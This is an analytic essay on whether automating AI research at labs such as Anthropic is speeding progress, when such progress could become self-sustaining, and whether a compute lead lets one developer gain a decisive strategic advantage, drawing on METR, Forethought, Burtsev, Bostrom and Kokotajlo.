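The hardest part of AI research to automate may be choosing what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction and asked its models what they would have done instead. A separate Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. When Anthropic repeated the test on moments when the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude can therefore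 help researchers who have gone off course, but it is still far from replacing a researcher who chooses well.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index covering all of the company's AI research. The index uses Epoch AI's six-level scale, on which AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. For more than 90% of the work, Claude did at least large pieces under close direction. It did none of the measured work without a person involved, so the automation share was still zero on a strict definition.

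The index also depends on Claude's judgement. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and separate Claude models assigned the ratings. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that do not depend on such ratings, including the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of wages.

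OpenAI said in a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the direction. Even a little human direction limits the gain. If an agent finishes an eight-hour task in half an hour but needs an hour of a person's time, the work goes about five times as fast, and an infinitely fast agent would make it only eight times as fast.

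In a demonstration that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents ran a research project on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching what the weak supervisor achieves alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97%, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Much research also has no score this clear to aim for.

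### Has the research sped up?

Automation matters for competition only if it makes models improve faster. Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress, and IFP noted in August 2026 that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up at all. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has since changed that assessment.

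METR estimates a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. Part of the disagreement with the earlier findings comes from models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes models Anthropic has not released. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August and concluded that it "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

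Taken at face value, METR's numbers mean that AI's contribution alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. By the automation formula, AI would have to automate at least 42% of the work to do that, even if its speed were unlimited. The 26% of work that Claude led in August would give a speed-up of at most 1.35, so the work that people and Claude do together must also be saving a lot of time. The speed-up in research is probably larger than 1.7, because some of Anthropic's progress comes from bigger training runs, which grow no faster than before.

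Staff put the effect much higher, estimating in informal polls in October that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and a person who works 12 times as fast does not make the whole company 12 times as fast if the results then have to wait for a review or available chips.

METR's finding is also relevant to the dispute over compute. If extra labour achieved nothing without extra experiments, AI assistance could not have produced most of the acceleration unless researchers had also run more experiments. METR is confident only that training compute did not grow faster, which leaves open how much Anthropic increased its research compute.

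Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. METR also lists weaknesses in the evidence. The index covers tasks with easily checked answers, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

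Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* complains that the redactions extend to the bottlenecks. METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. But METR changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the assessment, and Infobae reports that METR has no confidence in this conclusion. METR examined only Anthropic, so its figures cannot show whether rivals with more or fewer chips have sped up by the same amount.

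## At what point would AI research begin to accelerate itself?

METR concluded in its October assessment that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic. This speedup could be limited, like the gain from hiring more researchers, with progress slowing again as the easy ideas run out. Acceleration sustains itself only if each improvement in AI adds more research capacity than the next improvement requires.

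Many technologies help to improve themselves without causing runaway progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which run the software that engineers use to design better chips. But steady progress in semiconductors has required an ever-growing research effort. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s that if a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion." Cunningham and colleagues argue that this may not happen if ideas get harder to find, and they work out how strong the feedback would have to be to cause an explosion.

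### From algorithms to capability and back

They start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. If A is the efficiency of AI algorithms and L is research labour, then A improves at the rate

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

If λ is below 1, parallel teams duplicate some of each other's work. If β is above zero, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, L^λ · A^(−β). If the staff stays constant and β is 0.5, the growth rate halves every time A quadruples.

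Economists express such relationships as elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. In the Jones model, the elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A is 1 − β. With a constant staff, growth speeds up only if this elasticity is above 1, and in industries from farming to semiconductors it is well below 1.

AI adds a loop. Better algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of its two elasticities, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

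(algorithms → research) + (algorithms → capability) × (capability → research) > 1

where each arrow stands for an elasticity and "research" means dA/dt. Suppose the direct effect of A is 0.5, and algorithms that are 1% better make models 2% more capable. If 1% more capability speeds up research by 0.2%, the total is 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.9. AI then slows the decline in growth but does not stop it. If 1% more capability speeds up research by 0.3%, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates.

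A developer's stock of chips affects whether the condition is met only if it changes one of the elasticities, for example because experiments or training runs have become a bottleneck.

### Fifteen percent against nine

To estimate the condition from data, Cunningham and colleagues combine people, AI labour and experimental compute into a single quantity called research effort. They then rewrite the condition so that the product of three terms must exceed 1.

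- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to be tripling every year, so the return is ln(3)/ln(3), or 1.
- The effect of algorithms on capability is about 6.5 ECI points for each 2.72-fold gain in efficiency. They borrow this figure from the effect of training compute, assuming that better algorithms help as much as more chips.
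- The effect of capability on research is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. They have almost no evidence for this term, so they calculate how large it would have to be.

AI research would begin to accelerate itself if each point added to a model's score raised research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that rate, a 2.72-fold gain in algorithms adds 6.5 points, which raise research effort by another factor of 2.72, enough to produce the next gain of the same size. Anthropic would meet this condition if replacing Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, made the company's research 15% more productive.

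They compare this threshold with a survey of Anthropic's engineers, who reported that using Claude made them four times as productive. If AI gave no clear benefit at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is 16 points below Opus 4.8, the fourfold gain equals ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which is 2% to 4% per point by the same arithmetic. Gains on people's tasks also overstate the gain for research as a whole, because labour is only one input to research.

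But the 9% is an average over 16 points, and acceleration depends on the value of the latest one. If the value of a point had risen steadily from zero, the latest would be worth about 17%, which is above the threshold. With a twofold gain in productivity instead of a fourfold one, it would be worth about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but could become so soon.

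### How far the threshold moves

The 15% is no more certain than the 9%. It depends on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates range from 1.5-fold a year, for small training runs, to tenfold. It also depends on how fast research effort grows, which nobody outside the companies can measure well.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Required gain in research per ECI point |
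|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 3 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 3 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 23% |

With tenfold gains from algorithms, the threshold falls below 9% and the conclusion reverses. But combining the tenfold estimate with the lower growth rate for research effort may be misleading, because the estimate is recent and research effort has probably also grown faster lately. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues kept the lower growth rate because they did not know how much the companies spend on this.

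Spending offers another way to estimate the missing term. If a company divides its budget efficiently, the share it spends on an input equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. Cunningham and colleagues combine this rule with older estimates that one ECI point is worth as much as running 16% to 35% more copies of a model. At the upper end, a developer would reach the threshold only if it spent about half of its research budget on running AI researchers. At the lower end, even spending the whole budget this way would not be enough. No developer has published this share. If it is still small, the feedback will strengthen as companies shift spending towards AI labour, even if the models get no better at research.

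In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about how capability affects algorithmic progress, and they do not think the evidence for any bottleneck is strong enough to rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### The reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition by asking what happens to one small improvement. If it leads to a larger improvement in the next generation of models, the gain grows from generation to generation. If it leads to a smaller one, the gain fades. The reproduction number that separates these cases is

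R = χ · a / σ

Here *a* measures how strongly a gain in capability could raise the productivity of later research, and χ is the share of this potential that reaches the next model after testing, training and deployment. σ is the rate at which research gets harder as capability rises.

Suppose that a is 3 and σ is 2. If 63% of the potential gain reaches the next model, R is about 0.95, and if 70% does, R is 1.05. A developer could therefore cross the threshold by reviewing and using its AI's research more effectively, even without a better model. Even if an AI worked entirely alone, its developer could remain below the threshold if most of the AI's results failed to reach the next model.

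In Burtsev's minimal model, more compute doesn't change the level of capability at which R crosses the threshold. It lets a developer make more improvements per year but also uses up the easy ones sooner. These effects cancel, so R stays the same at any given level of capability. A developer with twice the chips still progresses faster and, if R rises with capability, crosses the threshold earlier.

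This result depends on what the minimal model leaves out. Burtsev notes that compute can change R if it increases χ or a, and that it can also shorten the development cycle. A developer whose agents produce more ideas than it can test might raise χ from 63% to 70% by buying chips for experiments. Near the threshold, a small compute advantage could then determine whether a developer is above or below it. The compute bottlenecks discussed in the previous section make this plausible, but nobody has measured χ.

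### A crossing that nobody notices

Crossing the threshold need not have a visible effect for years. Just above it, a small gain grows at the yearly rate

q(R − 1) / (1 + qRτ)

where τ is the length of the development cycle in years. The baseline rate q is the pace of progress multiplied by σ. With q equal to 1 per year, research without feedback would become 2.72 times less productive every year. For an R of 1.05 and a half-year cycle, the formula gives 0.05/1.525, or about 3.3% a year, so a gain takes about 21 years to double. Burtsev's full equation gives the other values in the table, where doubling the baseline rate stands for a developer that can do twice as much research.

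| Reproduction number | Doubling time, baseline rate 1 per year | Doubling time, baseline rate 2 per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 21 years | 14 years |
| 1.2 | 5.5 years | 3.7 years |
| 1.5 | 2.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 2 | 1.3 years | 0.9 years |

At an R of 0.95, a gain would lose half its size in about 20 years. If one developer were at 1.05 and another at 0.95, the same improvement would be about 3% larger after a year at the first and 3% smaller at the second. No current benchmark could detect the difference. The two companies would have nearly the same models, even though they were on opposite sides of a sharp mathematical boundary. The neutron count in Fermi's pile doubled in only two minutes at 1.0006 because each generation of neutrons took a fraction of a second.

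The length of the development cycle, τ, also limits how much compute can speed up progress. However much research a developer does, a gain cannot grow faster than ln(R)/τ per year. With an R of 1.05 and a half-year cycle, a gain takes at least seven years to double, and only a shorter cycle or a higher R can lower that minimum.

Feedback too weak to sustain itself still speeds up research, so rapid progress does not prove that a developer has crossed the threshold. The 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is therefore compatible with a reproduction number below 1.

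### How acceleration ends

Burtsev's model also allows the reproduction number R to fall back below 1. He supposes that a given approach to AI has a limit, and that σ rises as capability gets closer to it. If the remaining distance halves, σ doubles and R halves, unless the feedback has also strengthened.

To illustrate this, he simulated a developer starting in 2026. Without feedback, it would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, broad ability at human tasks) after 24 years, in line with surveys of experts. He placed AGI halfway to the limit and superintelligence, far above human ability, four-fifths of the way. The simulations differ only in the strength of the feedback. In all of them, χ rises from 50% towards 100% as capability increases.

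| Feedback strength a | Highest reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21 | 53 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

When a is 3, the reproduction number R starts at 0.75, peaks just above 1 and falls below 1 again well before AGI. Superintelligence still arrives after 25 years instead of 96. Much of that difference comes from accumulated feedback, including from the periods when R was below 1. In the second row, R never comes close to 1, but feedback still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years.

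Burtsev chose these strengths to show different kinds of behaviour, and no data support one over another. He adds that a new architecture or training method could move the limit further away and start another period of acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues describe temporary "growth spurts" with other causes. AI may speed up work on only some algorithms, and the rest then limit overall progress. Some algorithms can also improve only so far. If low-level code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double the code's speed. In a METR experiment that they cite, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while people kept finding gains at about $2,500 for each 1%. The agents' curve of progress against spending came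 from a single run.

Training compute could impose another ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues' extreme case of algorithms that favour large training runs has the formula

capability = min(A, T) · T

where T is training compute and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two numbers. Better algorithms help until A equals T and then do nothing, so on a fixed stock of chips capability stops at T². A compute margin would then set how far the acceleration goes, even if it had no influence on when it starts.

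They also offer a reply to this argument. Researchers may have found algorithms that need scale because growing compute gave them little reason to look for others. An AI with a fixed number of chips might look for methods that suit them.

### Forethought's estimates

Once AI can do all AI research, better software would directly increase the supply of AI researchers, because the same chips could run more of them or better ones. In a 2025 report for Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson measure the returns to this research by r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency supplies more research effort than the next doubling needs.

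*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares published estimates of r. Eth and Davidson estimate a range of 1 to 4, based on several areas of software. The table shows central values from other work and what each would imply if AI did all the research on a fixed number of chips and its parallel efforts never duplicated work. In that case, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r).

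| Source of the estimate | r | Change in the growth rate after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | falls to a quarter |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 3.2 times as fast |
| Language models | 1.89 | 26 times as fast |

Over ten doublings, which make software about 1,000 times as efficient, an r of 1.2 gives a noticeable acceleration, while an r of 1.89 gives something close to an explosion. The language-model estimate ranges from 1.07 to 3.21, so even this single estimate is consistent with either outcome.

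Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a central value of 1.2 for r, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Their forecast also depends on how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over and how far software is from the limits of efficiency, which are also uncertain. They estimate about a 60% chance that one year would bring more than three years of progress at the current pace, and about a 20% chance that it would bring more than ten.

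AI could make three years of progress in one year without self-sustaining acceleration. If full automation made research five times as fast and the pace then halved over the year, AI would still make more than three years of progress. This helps to explain why the 60% estimate is higher than the roughly 50% chance that Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives that software feedback alone would sustain acceleration. For a competitor, the initial jump could matter more than the value of r, because it comes first and does not depend on crossing any threshold.

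### The dispute over the parameters

Estimates based on computer vision and chess may be poor guides to research on language models, and most estimates measure savings in training compute. Once AI does the research, the compute needed to run a model matters more, because it determines how many AI researchers the available chips can support. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, therefore relies mainly on the falling cost of running open models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. After allowing for better hardware, Tadepalli estimates that the required compute fell 3.2-fold a year, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 6.8.

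He also objects to measuring research effort in a single unit, because this implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. For example, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

His alternative separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work a given amount of compute yields on those tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks, and the total supply of research labour stays fixed.

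The efficiency condition is met when efficiency grows faster than research staff, meaning the ratio of their growth rates exceeds 1. Tadepalli puts these rates at 0.92 and 0.86 (in logarithmic units per year), a ratio of 1.07. For capability, he obtains 3.45 from the growth of METR's time horizons and the distribution of task lengths. On these figures, each doubling of the time horizon automates 60% of the work that people still do.

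When he varied all the inputs over their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He says this share is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, and knowing its growth rate alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

The margin of 0.07 is too small to support a conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues put the growth of research effort at threefold a year, a rate of 1.10 in the same units. Using that figure instead of staff growth lowers the efficiency ratio to 0.84. Tadepalli counts only staff because his model contains no experimental compute, but he calls that omission an important limitation. The capability estimate also depends on the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test suite, and METR did not choose those tasks as a sample of AI researchers' usual work.

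Tadepalli's model also omits factors that could make acceleration more likely. It counts an AI's ability to choose research directions better than any person only as a gain in efficiency, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. People keep some share of the tasks at every stage of the model, so it is unsuitable for studying full automation, which Forethought considers.

As in Burtsev's minimal model, neither of Tadepalli's conditions depends on the number of chips. A developer with twice as many chips would do more research, but its efficiency and capability would still have to improve at the same relative rates for the acceleration to sustain itself.

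### When progress pays for chips

All these estimates hold the supply of chips fixed. In practice, developers can spend the revenue from better AI on more compute, and AI may also help design and manufacture chips. Forethought estimates about a 65% chance that feedback through chip technology alone would sustain accelerating progress, and about an 80% chance that feedback through chip production alone would.

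*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes such loops in a model of the whole economy. Advances in one field raise the productivity of research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback outweighs the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so the software loop does not have to be strong enough to cause this alone. In a simple simulation based on recent AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite.

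Davidson and colleagues answer the obvious objection to a result like this by arguing that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. The dispute is then about how long bottlenecks last. Tadepalli's capability estimate is an attempt to measure how quickly AI takes over tasks in AI research, while the 5% for other fields is an assumption of the simulation.

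Cunningham and colleagues expect feedback through the wider economy to be slower than feedback through software. But they point out that a version of this economic feedback already operates within individual companies, where revenue from better models pays for chips and data. A developer still below the software threshold can therefore use a lead in capability to increase its compute advantage.

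## When does a compute margin leave only one developer past a threshold?

A developer crosses the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration when its own feedback is strong enough, regardless of what its rivals do. A compute margin can leave just one developer past this or any other threshold, with lasting effects, only if three conditions hold. First, the transition from failure to success must be narrow enough that the leader's extra compute covers most of it. Second, the threshold must lie between the two developers' compute levels. Third, something lasting must happen before the follower crosses, because otherwise the leader has only had an early start.

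### The odds that a threshold lies in the gap

Nobody knows in advance how much compute an undiscovered ability will need. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere, on a log scale, within a range of three orders of magnitude that includes both developers. If one developer has twice the other's compute, they are 0.30 orders of magnitude apart, so the chance that the threshold lies between them now is 0.30/3, or 10%.

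| Compute margin | Orders of magnitude | Chance the threshold lies between them now | Time until the follower has the leader's present compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 0.08 | 3% | under a month |
| 2 times | 0.30 | 10% | about 3 months |
| 4 times | 0.60 | 20% | about 6 months |

The last column assumes that both developers' effective compute keeps growing 12 to 15 times a year. At that pace they need a little over two and a half years to cover the whole range, and the threshold lies between them for about three months of that time. The 10% therefore applies only to a single moment. If their methods are equally good, the developer with more compute always crosses the threshold first, and the other crosses about three months later.

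The more thresholds there are, the more likely it is that at least one falls between the two developers. If ten abilities had thresholds scattered independently over the same range, there would be a 65% chance that at least one fell between the developers. If models learn thousands of separate skills, as the quantization theory supposes, the leader would nearly always have some skills the follower lacks, though few would matter commercially or strategically.

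The leader's average advantage is the same whether the threshold is sharp or gradual. If the threshold is perfectly sharp, a developer with twice the compute has a 10% chance of being able to do something its rival cannot do at all, and otherwise has no advantage. If success instead climbs steadily from zero to 100% across the whole range, the same developer's success rate is ten percentage points higher than its rival's, wherever it stands in that range.

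These odds also assume that both developers use their chips equally well, but differences in method can outweigh a twofold margin, as they did between GPT-3 and LaMDA. If the efficiency of two developers' methods differs by a factor of three in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale), the developer with twice the chips has less effective compute about 26% of the time.

### The same path, a little later

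The time lead is how long after the leader the follower reaches the same level of capability. When progress speeds up further progress, the time lead and the capability gap can change in very different ways.

Suppose that two developers follow the law

dA/dt = A²

where A is a developer's own capability. The growth rate is then equal to A, so it doubles whenever A doubles. The leader starts at 1 and the follower at 1/1.2, or 0.83. The solutions are 1/(1 − t) for the leader and 1/(1.2 − t) for the follower.

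| Time | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.43 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.3 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.8 | 21 | 0.2 |

The capability ratio grows without limit, while the follower stays 0.2 time units behind the leader. One unit is the time the leader would take to grow 2.72-fold at its starting pace. If that pace is a tripling every year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues use for algorithms, a unit is about 11 months and the time lead is a little over two months. The formula gives the leader infinite capability at t = 1, which no real developer will have. If progress stopped at a capability of 100 instead, the follower would get there 0.2 units after the leader, and the ratio would return to 1.

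The time lead stays constant because the law contains nothing except A. It makes no reference to the date or to which developer is which. When the follower reaches the level at which the leader started, it is in exactly the leader's old position and goes through the same path from there. For any shared law dA/dt = f(A), the time lead is

time lead = ∫ dA / f(A), from the follower's level to the leader's

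The leader's progress adds time to the top of this interval, and the follower's progress removes the same amount from the bottom. For f(A) = A², the integral starts at 1/0.83 − 1/1 = 0.2 and stays constant.

How the capability ratio changes depends on the strength of the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues call exponential growth, which occurs at an elasticity of exactly 1, a knife-edge case between slowing and accelerating growth. The table applies one growth law of each kind to the same starting positions.

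| Law | Elasticity | Time lead | Ratio when the leader reaches 10 | Ratio when the leader reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dA/dt = √A | 0.5 | 0.17 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| dA/dt = A | 1 | 0.18 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| dA/dt = A² | 2 | 0.20 | 3 | 21 |

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same A² law to national economies. If two countries grow exponentially at the same rate, an economy eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large. Under the A² law, the larger economy grows at a faster rate and ends up with nearly all of the two countries' combined output.

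### A permanent advantage in speed

A compute margin gives a developer an early start and also lets it do more research every month. Suppose now that both developers start at 1, but the leader always progresses 1.2 times as fast as the follower would at the same level of capability.

The follower goes through the same levels as the leader but takes 1.2 times as long to reach each one, so the time lead at any level is 0.2 times the time the leader took to get there. Under exponential growth, the time lead grows for as long as the race lasts. Under dA/dt = A², the leader reaches infinity after 1/1.2, or 0.83, units of time, so the time lead levels off near 0.17 units, less than two months on the scale used above.

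| Follower's law | Time lead when the leader reaches 10 | Time lead when the leader reaches 100 | Capability ratio at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| dA/dt = √A | 0.72 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| dA/dt = A | 0.38 | 0.77 | 2.2 |
| dA/dt = A² | 0.15 | 0.165 | 17.5 |

A permanent speed advantage therefore gives a developer its longest lead in time when progress is slowing down, though the developer spends those years only slightly ahead. When progress accelerates strongly, it is far ahead, but only for a short time.

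A larger compute margin lengthens the leader's time lead, but only up to a limit. Under the A² law, a permanent twofold speed advantage gives a lead of at most 0.5 units, or about five and a half months, and a fourfold advantage gives at most 0.75 units, or about eight months. These figures may overstate the lead from a given compute margin, because twice the chips may yield less than twice the speed.

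### Bostrom's front-runner

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that fast progress favours the front-runner in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He says a project has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its technological and other advantages are sufficient for complete world domination. He argues that a project gets this advantage if its capability is far enough ahead of everyone else's, and that a faster takeoff widens the gap. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014) summarises the chapter containing this argument for an online reading group.

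Takeoff here means the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, gives Bostrom's three categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a fast one can be over in minutes. In the historical cases Bostrom considers, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A six-month lead is one fortieth of a 20-year takeoff, and the two projects would look similar at most points in it. In a one-week takeoff, the same lead would mean that the first project reaches superintelligence before the second begins its takeoff.

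Bostrom adds that a follower may be far behind even if its takeoff overlaps with the leader's. This also happens under the A² law. The follower goes from 3.3 to 4.8 while the leader goes from 10 to 100, because the leader takes only 0.09 units of time to do this and the follower is 0.2 units behind.

His argument works best after what he calls the crossover, the point when most of the inputs to further improvement come from the AI itself. Grace remarks in the discussion that before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A rapid advance in that period would move both the leader and the follower forward.

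### Kokotajlo's argument and his retraction

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a front-runner could win even without a fast takeoff. He accepts Paul Christiano's prediction that the arrival of advanced AI will be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He cites military history as evidence that a country 30 years ahead of all others could have conquered them. For instance, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough.

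Kokotajlo uses a toy model to reply to the usual objection that no single project can innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, every project makes discoveries at its own rate and either publishes them or keeps them secret. Each can use all the published discoveries plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most to work with, even though its rivals together discover far more, and its lead over the next project grows.

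Kokotajlo also argues that secrets would not leak faster just because research sped up. People would still work in ordinary companies and use ordinary computer networks, so a project might keep its secrets for three years as easily as it does now. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive advantage in such a gradual takeoff at 30% or more.

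In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later withdrew part of the argument and recommended leaving his essay out of a collection of the year's best posts. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If one project has 90 more secret ideas than another, and the other gains 30 ideas a year, the lead is three years. If everyone starts to innovate ten times as fast, a 90-idea lead lasts less than four months. To keep a three-year lead, the front-runner would need to be 900 ideas ahead.

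Whether the lead in ideas grows that much depends on where the ideas come from. It does if every project keeps everything secret. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them increases, but the second car stays three seconds behind, just as the time lead stays constant in the A² example.

He then supposes that the leading project makes only 10% of its discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public sources. In his comparison, a strong wind now provides 90% of the acceleration and pushes both cars equally. The distance between the cars still grows a little, but the time between them shrinks greatly.

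In a simple model, growth is exponential overall, and a share s of each developer's progress comes from its own stock of ideas while the rest comes from a common pool. When the pace of progress rises by a factor of g, the gap in ideas grows by a factor of only g^s, so the time lead changes by a factor of g^(s−1).

| Share of progress from a developer's own ideas | What remains of a three-year lead after a tenfold speed-up |
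|---|---|
| 100% | 36 months |
| 50% | 11 months |
| 30% | 7 months |
| 10% | 4.5 months |

Spillover, the progress a follower gains from the leader's work, erodes a time lead most when progress is accelerating. Kokotajlo concluded that there is "a strong automatic force" against a decisive advantage to the extent that many projects share in the takeoff. But he still held that the necessary lead shrinks as progress speeds up, and he thought that a single corporation with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff would probably have enough for a decisive advantage.

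One reader asked whether the ability to dominate others might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky." The question matters because, under the table's assumptions, the front-runner holds 26% more ideas than before even in the 10% case. The shrinking time lead protects others if winning takes months of work outside the laboratory, but not if some fixed number of secret ideas is enough to win.

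How much spills over is uncertain. Forethought finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection to its own argument about countries, because a follower can copy what the leader had to discover, and companies in the leading country will want to sell their products abroad. It concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

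A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* at LessWrong expects leaks to become rare once AI systems do all the research, since no people would then hold the important secrets and no human spy could join the team. The commenter thinks a head start of years would then certainly let even a small nation outgrow the rest of the world, and a head start of months might. This is plausible once AI systems do all the research, but it doesn't help a front-runner earlier, while its researchers still direct the work and know how it is done.

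### When two developers share a threshold

Spillover can also change whether anyone crosses a threshold at all. Burtsev's reproduction number shows whether a small gain in capability grows or fades from one generation of models to the next, and he extends it to several developers by using a matrix. Each diagonal entry is one developer's own reproduction number. Each of the other entries is how much one developer's gains contribute to another's later progress, through publications, shared tools or staff who change jobs. The group as a whole amplifies its gains if the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is above 1.

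By this formula, two developers that are each below the threshold alone can be above it together. Suppose both have a reproduction number of 0.8, and each also passes gains to the other with a strength of 0.3. If both make an improvement of size 1, each gets 0.8 from its own work in the next round and 0.3 from its rival's, for a total of 1.1. The round after that gives each 1.21. Without the exchange, each developer's improvements would shrink to 0.8 and then 0.64.

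Developers must learn from each other in both directions to raise their joint number above their own. For two equal developers, the joint number is their own number plus the square root of the product of the two transfers. If the leader learns nothing from the follower, that product is zero and the joint number falls back to their own number, 0.8, however much the follower learns from the leader. A front-runner that stops publishing may therefore lose too if its rivals stop in return, because the whole group, including the front-runner, could fall back below the threshold.

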